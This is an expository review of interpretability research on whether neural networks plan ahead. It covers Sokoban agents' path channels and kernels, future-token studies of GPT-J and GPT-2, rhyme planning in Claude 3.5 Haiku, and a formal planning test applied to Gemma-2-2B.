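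The three conditions applied unchanged to Mini PacMan, but the concept that had worked so well in Sokoban did not carry over. If the team had treated that concept as part of the definition, they would have had to report that the Mini PacMan agent does not plan. They treated it as a guess, so they could replace it and keep looking. However, a team that can keep trying new concepts will eventually find one that a probe can decode. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they report no steering experiments for this agent.

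## Sokoban: planning read from the network's weights

Bush and colleagues saw routes grow from boxes and from targets, but only in arrows they had decoded on a handful of levels. A network's weights are the same on every level, so a procedure found there doesn't depend on the choice of examples. Taufeeque and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, looked for such a procedure in the weights of the DRC(3,3) network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, their final account, was published in 2026. An earlier version, *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), used bolder terms.

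Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of the 32 forms a map of the board, called a channel, when taken across all the squares, so the network has 96 channels. At each update, small grids of weights called kernels determine how the values in one channel affect those in another. Every square uses the same kernels, so they can do the same thing anywhere on the board.

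### A map for each direction

The team looked at every channel while the network played, guessed what it marked and then tested the guess. They sorted the channels into these groups:

| Group | Channels | What the values mark |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | Squares from which the agent will walk in one particular direction |
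| Combined paths | 29 | Planned moves in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Targets, and in some channels boxes or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups, 59 channels in all, are the path channels. A route is a chain of marks on adjacent squares, each pointing to the next.

One map for each direction would not be enough when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network handles this with short-term channels, which cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term channels, which cover about ten to 50 steps ahead. A long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened, and then it appears in a short-term channel. Together, the channels predict moves up to 50 steps ahead with an AUC above 95%. AUC is the chance that a square where the move will happen has a higher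 value than a square where it won't, so guessing would give 50%.

To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to reproduce each channel as a weighted sum of 17 features, five describing the present board and twelve describing future moves. For the box channels, the sums had a 66% correlation with the real values, compared with 21% when they used only the present board. For the combined channels, the correlation was 48%, not much higher than the 40% for unlabeled channels. The team considers these figures lower bounds because yes-or-no features can't capture values that build up gradually. Even so, the labels describe the box channels much better than they describe the combined ones, which are the largest group.

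The team then tested whether the network depends on the plan it has stored. They replaced the values in a group of channels with what the network would have computed from the previous board alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes anything the channels had accumulated over earlier moves. On medium-difficulty levels, replacing the values in the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while replacing those in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Replacing the values in 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the difference isn't due to the number of channels.

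In another test, the researchers edited the channels on 10,000 moves to make the agent take a different action. Editing the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for steering with Garriga-Alonso and colleagues' probe for box directions. Editing the agent channels succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the corresponding probe. The researchers attribute the agent channels' lower success rate to moves on which the agent was pushing a box, when those channels have little influence. The test measures only the next move, so it can't show that an edited mark makes the network build a different route.

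### One box with two routes

The team followed the channels in a level where a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down and then right or right and then down. The table follows the route tick by tick from the start of the level:

| Tick | State of the path channels |
|---|---|
| 2 | Parts of both routes are visible, and "down" and "right" are about equally strong on the box's square |
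| 3 to 5 | The marks spread along both routes, from the box and from the target |
| 6 | "Down" wins on the box's square |
| 8 | The kernels have finished extending the routes |

The first marks come from the encoder, the part of the network that processes the picture of the board. The encoder only multiplies and adds, so the researchers could combine its kernels with those that follow into a single 9 × 9 kernel that maps the picture directly to a channel. These combined kernels respond to a box or a target a few squares away. In the box-right channel, for example, they place marks to the right of a box and to the left of a target.

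Other kernels then lengthen the marks. If we number the squares in a row from left to right, a simplified version of the update for the box-right channel R is

R_new(x) = f · R(x − 1) + b · R(x + 1) − stop(x)

The weight f extends the route forward because a box pushed right from square x − 1 arrives on x, where the default is to push it right again. The weight b extends the route backward because a box that has to leave x + 1 must first get there, and a push right from x would bring it there. The two weights thus encode where a push leaves a box in Sokoban.

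The kernels that lengthen a route in a straight line have larger weights than those that pass a mark from one direction's channel to another's, so the network tends to continue straight and turn only when it can't. The term stop(x) stands for negative contributions near targets, walls and other boxes. Separating these contributions from the rest in one box-right channel showed that the extension kernels spill over onto the squares of the box and the target, and that the encoder and the target channels cancel the spill.

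The choice between "down" and "right" comes from the kernels between the short-term channels. Each direction reinforces itself and weakens the others on the same square. If s is the strength of the reinforcement and c that of the inhibition, one direction's lead over another contributes s + c times its size to the next update, instead of the s times it would contribute without inhibition. Over several ticks, even a small lead can become decisive. In this level the lead comes from the weights, because "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right". When the team set the kernels between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active. They ran this ablation on a level built to have two equally good routes, so it doesn't measure how often such ties occur in ordinary play.

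This inhibition appeared early in training. After 19 million of two billion training steps, the average weights were already positive within a direction and negative between directions, and they kept growing.

### How a blocked path weakens

The same kernels can erase a route. When a route runs into a wall, the channels take negative values there. The backward kernel, which otherwise extends a route from the target towards the box, passes these values back along the route. The marks fade from the end until a different continuation can replace them. In the example Taufeeque and colleagues showed at the conference, removing the negative values made the agent ignore the wall.

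For a broader test, the team collected cases in which a mark lost more than half its strength in one step, right after a neighbouring square had turned negative. When they made the neighbour's value positive, the mark survived in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels but only 48.9% in the short-term ones. The team argues that negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as the competition between directions, and that leaving out those cases would raise the figure. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The evidence that fading marks depend on negative neighbours is good for distant parts of a plan but mixed for the moves the agent is about to make.

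### A prediction about larger boards

If each square passes on only part of the value it receives, the value should fade before a long route is complete. If each square passed on 90%, for instance, only 12% would be left after 20 squares. The network learned on 10 × 10 boards, where this rarely matters. On larger boards it fails some simple levels, and the marks in its channels fade after 10 to 15 squares.

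Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. The original network solved a zigzag level up to 15 × 15, while the altered one solved it up to 25 × 25. The original solved another level at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30, while the altered one solved it up to 40 × 40. A small probe chose the moves in these runs because the network's output stage only fits small boards. With a factor of 1.4, the plan on the largest board got stuck in a loop and the other activations changed chaotically.

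This repair seems hard to find from the probes alone, and it is some of the best evidence that the team understood why long plans fail. But it supports the general idea of fading better than the particular role of the path kernels. Strengthening only the kernels of the path channels should have been enough if only those kernels mattered, but it was less effective.

### The vocabulary of classical search

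Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs. The network has something similar to each, with differences that they mostly point out themselves:

| Part | In classical search | In the network |
|---|---|---|
| State | A complete description of each position considered | No complete description; the network treats each box separately and spreads its route over many squares |
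| Transition model | Computes the state that follows an action | Kernels that shift a mark by one square, with negative values at obstacles |
| Heuristic | Chooses which state to explore next | Straight extension before turns, and a poorly understood pull towards nearby boxes and targets |
| Value function | Scores the results so that the best plan can win | The strength of the marks, which changes as they reinforce and weaken each other |

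The network extends many pieces of route during the same tick, whereas a classical program would explore its options in sequence. Each layer of the network also holds its own version of the plan.

The team had wanted to find a planning network well before this study. A FAR.AI researcher describes the start of the project in the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. In early 2023 the researcher had studied a network that solves mazes by marking dead ends with negative values, which spread back to a junction when every branch beyond it is negative. The researcher considered this network technically a learned optimizer, but one with too narrow a range of goals to be very useful to study. By the time the team examined the Sokoban network, they had seen a mechanism much like backtracking, and Bush and colleagues had reported routes growing from both ends, so the team knew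 what to look for in the kernels.

The terms "transition model" and "value function" seem to have come after the team had described the channels and kernels by what they do on the board. In the acknowledgements of the earlier version, the team thanks a colleague, Chris Cundy, for insisting on a short takeaway, and says it would not otherwise have realised that its mechanisms correspond to components of classical planning. So the team is unlikely to have found these parts only because classical search has matching components, although the names may have made the parts look more like those components than they are.

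The team became more cautious about some of these names. The earlier version's title mentions a transition model and a value function. The final paper's summary calls the kernels "part of a learned transition model" and the algorithm "planning-like", and doesn't mention a value function. The conference slides use the phrase "sort of a value function".

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with one route of 13 squares and another of seven, and started the network with all but the last two squares of each route already drawn in. The network chose the longer route because its mark reached the target more strongly. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. They conclude that the network takes whichever route connects first, even though the reward in training penalised every step. It usually picks short routes because they usually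 connect sooner.

The strength of a mark therefore depends more on how close the route is to completion and how it got there than on the route's length, so it doesn't measure how good the outcome is in that respect. This may be why Garriga-Alonso and colleagues found no sign of separate values for competing plans. If the routes compete directly, the network doesn't need to represent a value for each one.

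Whether this counts as search depends on how much the comparison has to involve. The network keeps two routes for one box active at once and suppresses one of them, so it does compare routes in some sense. The pictures of growing routes could not establish this. But the network compares routes by strength, and the account does not show it comparing whole solutions to a level. In the earlier version, the team said they had found a learned optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. That definition requires an explicitly represented objective, which is hard to reconcile with a network whose preference for short routes, for example, exists only as a side effect of how the kernels extend them.

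### Agreement with the probes

The two studies examined different networks with the same structure. Bush and colleagues gave their network a code for each square's contents as input and trained it for an eighth as many steps as Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs. The studies aren't fully independent, because Garriga-Alonso is an author of both and Taufeeque and colleagues thank Bush for discussions. Still, their findings mostly agree, even though Bush and colleagues relied on probes and Taufeeque and colleagues on individual channels and kernels.

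Both studies found plans in all three layers, made of directions attached to squares. The kernels also confirm that routes grow from both ends. They support Bush and colleagues' suspicion that the box routes come first, since the agent channels copy the box channels, shifted to the square where the agent has to stand to push. Other kernels in the agent channels then connect the agent with the boxes.

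The weights give a more detailed picture than the probes on two points. Bush and colleagues' label for a square covers only the next push from it, so their probes couldn't have found that the network stores a second, later push in a separate channel. Inhibition between directions could also explain why their agent sometimes kept to its old route after they had opened a shorter one, because a finished route would suppress the first marks of a new one. Nobody has tested that explanation on their agent.

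Their assumption that the network stores information about a square at the matching place holds only approximately in the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. Most of its channels are shifted, usually by one square, and the team had to correct for this before the maps lined up with the board. A probe limited to one place could have missed part of the plan in this network.

To test whether the account holds beyond one network, the team trained four more with different random starting weights. They used a program, rather than inspection by eye, to select the channels whose values predict future moves. All four networks had short-term and long-term channels and extension kernels, and most had the inhibition between directions. Such a program can find only channels that fit the expected pattern, so the results are little evidence of what else those networks do.

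### What the account leaves out

The team calls the work a partial reverse-engineering, and 21 channels still have no label. The clear pattern for extending a route appears in the average over many kernels, but most of the individual kernels that connect box-down channels with each other lack it. The account also largely ignores a second memory that each layer keeps, though replacing that memory with its average at the start of every move lowered performance by about 21%.

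A larger omission is that Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when or why the agent switches between boxes. It sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, turns to a second and then goes back to the first, which saves steps. Much of the difficulty of Sokoban is in choosing the order in which to move the boxes. Bush and colleagues' corridor levels suggest that their agent can detect conflicts between its plans, but the kernels described so far mainly explain how the network finds a route for a single box. Small changes that seem irrelevant, such as moving the agent by one square, can also make the network choose a different plan, which isn't always better.

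## Rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a plan found where improvisation was expected

The obvious place for a chess or Sokoban network to store a future move is the square where the move will happen. A language model has no board and writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its basic training only teaches it to predict the next token. Anyone looking for a plan therefore has to decide what the plan would be about and where in the text the model would keep it. The first studies of language models avoided this decision by looking for any information about later tokens, and then for the reason it was there.

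### Later tokens in a present activation

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers. They tried to recover what the model would write further on from its activations at one token in one layer. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Its activations at "in" must contain "New", the next word it outputs. The researchers tested whether those activations also contain "York".

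In the method that worked best, the researchers copied the activations from "in" into the same layer of a second run, on an unrelated prompt, and checked whether the second run produced the tokens of the first. For the unrelated prompt they used ten artificial tokens, which they had trained to bring out as much information as possible. The second run predicted the token after next correctly in more than 48% of cases, with the best results from the middle layers. A bigram baseline, which predicts each token only from the one before it, was correct in 20.1%.

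The baseline matters because the second run also received the correct token in between, and a model can easily predict "York" from "New" alone. The test tokens were also easier to predict than average, since Pal and colleagues drew them only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy ranged from 26% where the model was least confident to 95% where it was most confident.

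This doesn't yet amount to look-ahead, which would require the representation of "York" to influence the choice of "New". The experiment did not test whether it does. The model may simply have recalled the name of a city, which would explain both why the activations at "in" contain "York" and why the model outputs "New".

### Computing something for later use

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offered two explanations for such results. In "pre-caching", the model computes something at the current token because it will be useful later, even if it is useless now. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what helps it predict the next token, and that information happens to help with later predictions too.

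To separate the two, they changed how the model learns. When a model makes a bad prediction at the twentieth token, ordinary training also adjusts how it processed the first nineteen, because the twentieth draws on them through attention. This is what could teach a model to prepare for the future. Wu and colleagues blocked these adjustments, so that the model learned to process each token only for the sake of the very next prediction. They called this myopic training and defined the myopia gap as

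gap = L(myopic) − L(ordinary)

where L is the average of −log p, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. A large gap means that preparing for later tokens matters.

They first checked the method on an artificial task. The model read a series of random numbers and, at unpredictable points, had to output a sum of the sines of the last ten. A small network can hardly compute ten sines at once, but the task is easy if it computes each sine as the number arrives. The ordinary model solved it almost perfectly, while the myopic model did only slightly better than always answering zero.

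On natural text, the gap was small. GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, had a loss of 3.28 after ordinary training and 3.40 after myopic training. The difference of 0.12 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The researchers also trained a model solely to predict the next token, using information about earlier tokens supplied by an ordinary model. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small models. In tests on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important with size.

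Calling a computation pre-caching is a claim about why training produced it, and implies little about what it represents. A model can pre-cache without planning, for example by computing the sine of a number it has already received, since that value is not a future step. A word planned for later might also help the model choose the next word, in which case it would count as a breadcrumb instead.

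Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, tested whether pre-caching explains what Pal and colleagues found. They removed features from Gemma 2 2B one at a time and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further on. The features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than other features did. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for the breadcrumbs explanation, in which later tokens are readable mainly because predictions at different positions need similar information. However, the result concerns short distances in general text and doesn't rule out that a model prepares further ahead when the text requires it.

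They also found that myopic training greatly increased the loss of tiny models trained on children's stories, from 2.53 to 3.29. This seems to conflict with the small gap in GPT-2. However, their myopic training is stricter because it also blocks some of the learning by which a later token gets better at reading earlier ones, so the two gaps are not directly comparable.

How far ahead a model prepares may depend largely on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures how much information a model's computation before it produces any output shares with each later token. On strings generated from a formal grammar, this information mostly concerned the next few tokens. On path-finding problems, where an early step determines whether the path reaches its goal, the computation also contained a good deal of information about later positions. Writing rhyme resembles path-finding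 because a poet who ignores the end of the line may find that no word both rhymes and makes sense there.

### What improvisation would have looked like

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model that the company had released the previous October. In one study, the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku completes it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

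The researchers considered two ways Haiku could write a rhyming line. It could improvise, writing word by word and choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it could plan, choosing possible final words first and then writing a line that leads to one of them. They expected improvisation, since the model learns to predict one word at a time. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead".

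They also expected an improvising model to have two parallel paths just before the final word, one favouring words that make sense and one favouring words that rhyme. Only "rabbit" would get strong support from both. A planning model should instead represent "rabbit" before it starts the second line.

This contrast is much less detailed than the definition Bush and colleagues had used for Sokoban. It leaves out evaluating plans and predicting consequences, and it doesn't specify the form of the plan. But the final word should first appear at a different place in the text under each alternative, and the team had a tool that could find the word at any position.

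### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The tool produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influenced one another on a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of 30 million features to replace the layers of Haiku that process each token separately. Combined with the original attention, these features form a replacement model that approximates Haiku and is easier to interpret.

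The replacement is imperfect, so for each prompt the researchers add correction terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also copy the attention weights from Haiku's own run. Then they trace influences backwards from an output word. A program removes the weakest connections, and a person labels the remaining features and groups similar ones.

Tracing back from "rabbit" led to the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line, rather than to the two parallel paths. Important parts of the circuit were there. Features active on "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for words that rhyme with "eet", "it" or "et". Those activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". At the last position before "rabbit", the candidate features from the line break then strengthened a feature for outputting that word. Other features promoted parts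 of possible endings, such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" shares with "grab".

The graph alone doesn't establish that Haiku planned the word. It describes the replacement model, which may reach the same output as Haiku in a different way. Even if Haiku does represent rabbits at the line break, it might do so only because the first line mentions a carrot. It could then write the second line without using that representation and draw on the association only when choosing the last word.

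### Changing the planned word

The researchers therefore intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a "green" feature found in another poem, Haiku wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. So the features at the line break influence a word several tokens later.

To test whether location mattered, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added "green" at one token after another. This changed the probability of the final word only at the line break. If adding "green" merely made Haiku more likely to mention the colour, it should also have worked at later tokens, perhaps even better near the end. The "green" feature also responds to the word in many kinds of text, including misspellings, so it isn't specific to rhyming. It seems to function as a plan because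 of its position at the line break.

To test whether Haiku uses the stored word only at the end of the line, the team computed a second graph for "like", the fourth word of the second line. The same "rabbit" features also influenced this word, and they strengthened features that usually precede comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Haiku chose different intermediate words that led up to "habit". This is the study's best evidence for planning, because a later word influenced the choice of an earlier one. It meets the definition of look-ahead and goes beyond anything in the two earlier studies of language models. It is also evidence of backward planning, in which the model chooses intermediate words to lead to the target.

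To test more than this one couplet, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. If they tried both words in every poem, that is 35 successes in 50 attempts. They don't report how often a random feature of similar strength would have disrupted the ending, but random disruption would hardly produce the chosen word so often.

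The published examples show how the rest of the line adapts to the injected word. One poem begins with the moon's "gentle light", and without intervention Haiku ends the second line in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote about lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit". In three of the four published poems, the "rabbit" line contains a comparison with "like a", as in the original couplet, but none of the "green" lines does. These examples are selected successes, so they can't show how common the pattern is. They are consistent with the idea that Haiku fits the sentence structure to the final word.

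None of the eight altered lines in the examples rhymes with the line before it, which Lindsey and colleagues don't discuss. Once the researchers had planted a word, Haiku wrote towards it even though this broke the couplet's rhyme. It may have rejected the planted word in some of the 30% of cases that failed, but the study doesn't describe them. The poem study therefore has little evidence that Haiku evaluates its plans, which Bush and colleagues required of a planner. Haiku presumably checks the rhyme when it generates the candidates, and a planted word bypasses this step.

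One of the printed successes is also odd because the line ends in "a timid hare" when "rabbit" was injected. The team may have counted it as close enough. The result suggests that the feature sometimes stands for the animal more than for the word, in which case Haiku's plan doesn't settle which word to use. A poet would have to choose soon, because "hare" and "rabbit" rhyme with different words.

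### Two candidates and the question of search

Lindsey and colleagues write in their discussion that the poem "contains the signatures of planning". In particular, they mention that Haiku considers several alternatives and doesn't simply predict its own future output, and that pushing it towards one alternative changes what it writes. They call working backwards from the goal another hallmark of planning.

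Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, and suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to end the line with "habit" instead. This shows that Haiku represented two possible endings. It is less clear whether Haiku compared them. The rhyme features may activate every fitting word to some degree, with the carrot in the first line giving "rabbit" an advantage. Nothing in the study shows Haiku working out what line each word would lead to and choosing the word with the better line. Cruz's chess positions with two good first moves also left it unclear whether the network compared its options. The couplet therefore supports look-ahead with more than one candidate, but doesn't settle whether Haiku searched among them.

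### Planned words in about half the poems

A footnote reports that the team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that their dictionary may lack features for some of the planned words, or that Haiku may not always plan.

Both explanations are plausible. Thirty million features have to cover everything Haiku can write about in many languages, so a rare word may not have a feature of its own. But the end of a line is also sometimes so predictable, or the rhyme so easy, that improvising would be enough. Deciding between the explanations would require a way of detecting planned words that doesn't rely on the dictionary. For instance, one could copy all the activations at the line break from one poem into another, and see whether the second poem then ends like the first in cases where the dictionary had shown nothing.

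The 70% success rate measures how often Haiku follows a word that somebody else put at the line break, so it doesn't show how common planning is. A model might be able to use such a word in nearly every poem and still put one there itself only some of the time. Other researchers have since tested open models for rhyme planning. One study used a formal definition, and another compared many models.

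### What the team had fixed beforehand

Before they had any results, the researchers had a contrast between planning and improvisation, a rhyming prompt and a general-purpose tool. They had not set a threshold for how many poems a planned word would have to appear in, or for how large an effect on the final word would count. Finding planned words in half the poems could therefore have been a success or a disappointment, depending on the claim.

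One well-tested couplet is enough to show that Haiku can plan a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs and warn that they are a biased sample. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they write mainly about those. The footnote is the study's only support for the stronger claim that Haiku usually writes poetry this way. Anthropic writes in its summary, without qualification, that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead", which goes further than the footnote supports.

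The "signatures of planning" also appear only in the discussion, after the results. Considering several alternatives is a more demanding criterion than the original contrast, which only required Haiku to choose an ending before starting the line. The criteria are reasonable and resemble those in older definitions of planning, but nobody had written them down as tests, so Haiku could not have failed them.

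The team labelled and grouped the features before measuring what the interventions did, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the outcome. They tried to choose which cases to study before running the follow-up experiments. They acknowledge that they did not preregister hypotheses or make a blinded comparison. The result also contradicted their expectation, which makes it less likely that they read a plan into an ambiguous diagram, but this does not protect against errors in the tool.

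The interventions can produce agreement with the graph that isn't evidence for it. To change a feature, the researchers hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values, which guarantees that the direct effects on other features within those layers match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the text Haiku writes, which the method doesn't guarantee. The most important results in the poem are of this kind.

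### What the tool can see

The graph traces influences wherever they come from, so it led back to the line break without anyone having to guess that the plan would be there. A researcher who expected improvisation and used only probes might have trained them on the last few words of the line, where the rhyme has to be resolved. Finding the final word there would have seemed to confirm that the model was improvising.

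It does favour some kinds of plan over others. A feature for "rabbit" is easy to recognise because it responds to rabbits in other texts. Suppose Haiku had planned only that the line should end on an animal, or in a bitter tone, or with a two-syllable word stressed on the first syllable. It might have stored that plan as a combination of many weak features, each with an unremarkable label, and a person looking at the graph would probably have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that more complex plans can't all have their own entries in a fixed list of features, and they ask how features combine to represent them.

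The larger omission is attention. The researchers copy the attention weights from Haiku's own run, so a graph can show that information from the line break reached the end of the line, but not why Haiku read the line break at that moment. That timing is an important part of any plan for a rhyme, because Haiku has to retrieve the word when the line is ready to end and avoid writing it earlier.

An attribution graph of this kind would have treated the weights of L12H12, the head behind much of the chess evidence, as fixed numbers. This can leave out important steps. In the same collection of case studies, when Haiku names the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seems to work by changing where attention heads attend. The researchers call this step invisible to their method and a kind of counterexample to it.

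### Probes for the wrong quantity

Some of the same researchers later compared planning with improvisation on a different task. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. Suppose the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word needs ten, including its space and full stop, Haiku should start a new line because only eight are left. Haiku receives text as tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out all of these lengths.

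The researchers first tried to understand this using only probes and activation patching, partly to test whether they needed features at all. They made little progress. In hindsight, they write, they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They hadn't realised that Haiku represents the number of characters so far separately from the line width, or that it represents the width only on the line breaks. They had also started with probes that look for a quantity along a single straight direction.

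Haiku stores the number of characters so far along a twisting curve through about six dimensions. Someone who had identified this count as the right quantity could still mistake its form, because a linear probe predicts it very accurately, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect). They could reasonably conclude that Haiku stores the count along a straight line. Certain attention heads use the curve by rotating it so that it lines up with the curve for the line width when the limit is near. To find this, Gurnee and colleagues had to extend the earlier method and trace which features determine where a head attends.

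The task also involves a little look-ahead. In the example, one of the two strongest influences on the feature that predicts a line break is a feature for the next word, "aluminum". Haiku's prediction of a break therefore depends partly on a word that would come after it. But one could also see "aluminum" as just the main alternative to a line break for the next token, and the look-ahead is much shorter than in the poem.

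The study is good evidence that a precise idea of the target can slow researchers down when it is wrong, but weaker evidence that they can do without one. After finding the relevant features, Gurnee and colleagues were still confused about what the features represented. Dozens seemed related to line breaks, and looking at example texts did not reveal how they differed. The researchers understood the features only after building artificial texts with known line widths and measuring how each feature responded, which required hypotheses about what the features might be counting.

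## A formal test for planning, applied to Gemma-2-2B

Lindsey and colleagues named the signatures of planning only after tracing Haiku's circuit. Five months later, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the contrast between planning and improvisation into written criteria that a model can fail, and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. Google trained the base version to predict text, and trained the instruction-tuned version further to follow requests.

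### Two conditions

Suppose the model is about to output the token yₙ, and a later token of its output is yₘ. A feature f in layer l, active at some earlier token t, adds a direction W_l[f] to the activations. At the end of its computation, the model multiplies its activations by a fixed matrix U to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. One can apply the same matrix directly to the feature's direction:

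scores = U · W_l[f]

The first condition, future-token encoding, holds if yₘ is among the K highest-scoring tokens. In the published examples K is 10, so a feature counts as encoding "rabbit" if "rabbit" is one of the ten tokens it most directly promotes.

The second condition, precursor influence, requires an intervention. The researchers subtract αW_l[f] from the activations at layer l and token t, for some α > 0, and let the model write on. Three things have to happen:

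1. The next token yₙ changes.
2. At least one of the tokens between yₙ and yₘ changes.
3. yₘ disappears from the output.

The model is planning for yₘ while it predicts yₙ if some feature at an earlier token meets both conditions.

The requirement that the next token change excludes cases where a model merely recalls a fact early, as GPT-J may have done with "York". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that already represents "Austin" after reading "The capital of Texas". The next word is "is" with or without that representation.

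Nainani and colleagues use the two conditions to sort features into four classes:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Planning | The feature meets both conditions for a token that is not in the prompt |
| Improvisation | The feature encodes a later token but affects the output only just before that token |
| Neither | The feature encodes no later token; it may support grammar or formatting |
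| Can't say | The later token is already in the prompt, or the intervention turns the output into nonsense |

The paper's definition of "improvisation" covers more than writing without any representation of a later word. A model that stored "rabbit" at the line break but used it only to write the last word would also count as improvising.

The paper doesn't claim that its definitions are complete, and it lists four working assumptions. The first is that if the model is planning for a token, the circuit that produces the next token contains features related to the planned token. The second is that a feature is related to a token if that token is among the top K tokens the feature promotes. The third is that a plan affects the tokens leading up to its goal. The fourth is that subtracting a feature suppresses the concept that feature represents.

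### Narrowing the search

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and the team's dictionary has 16,384 features for each. In a text of 100 tokens, that makes about 43 million combinations of layer, feature and token to test (the paper gives a tenth of this, apparently by mistake). The team therefore narrowed the search in stages:

1. For each token the model predicts, they estimate which combinations matter most to that prediction. They keep the smallest set that preserves at least 60% of the original result when they set all the others to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000.
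2. They discard every feature that encodes no later token, and group the rest by layer, position and the later token they encode.
3. They subtract each group as a whole, at several strengths, and check for the three changes.
4. In groups that pass, they work backwards through the text to find the earliest feature whose removal still deletes the later token.
5. They test the remaining features just before the later token. Those that matter only there count as improvisation.

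The team calls this pipeline semi-automated. It has no fixed threshold for when altered text counts as nonsense, which they say should be improved.

### The couplet that ends in "habit"

Given the line about the man who saw a carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The team ran the pipeline on every prediction leading up to the last word and found no features that met both conditions, so by their definition the model did not plan this line.

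The researchers then inspected the circuit for "habit" by hand. One group of features responded to sounds such as "/t/" and "/et/", and another to phrases expressing compulsion, such as "had to grab" or "must". Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word. The researchers' "working hypothesis" is that Gemma combined sound and theme cues at the end of the line. The paper's abstract states without this qualification that Gemma solves the task through improvisation.

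The sound features are a reason to keep the qualification. Suppose that at the end of the first line, the model represented that the next line should end in the sound "-abit", and then chose its words accordingly. A feature for this sound might promote word fragments without having "habit" in its top ten. The pipeline would then discard the feature at the second stage, before testing whether it influenced the line. The team does not report steering with the sound features it found.

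Other language models do seem to store rhymes as sounds. Hanna and Ameisen found that models of the Qwen-3 family represent a rhyme through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used directions that stand for a whole family of rhyming words to change the rhyme in 23 open models, with varying success. A definition of planning can include such plans. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) counts a position as a causally active planning site if swapping in activations from a run with another rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme. This test applies whether the activations specify a word or only a sound.

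Even the plan in the Haiku couplet on which Nainani and colleagues modelled their definition doesn't meet the second condition at every word. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which begins with the same three words as the original line. The plan therefore fails the test while Haiku is predicting "His", because suppressing "rabbit" doesn't change the next token. The pipeline would probably still find the plan, since it tests each word in turn. At the fourth word, "like" changes to "a", the following words change too, and "rabbit" disappears.

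The formal test requires an intermediate token to change, so a plan that affects only the word directly before its goal can never pass. Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test of planning uses phrases like "an accountant", in which the noun determines the article. No token stands between the article and the noun, so there is no intermediate token to change. Nainani and colleagues write that their criteria work at any distance, but this is wrong for a distance of one token.

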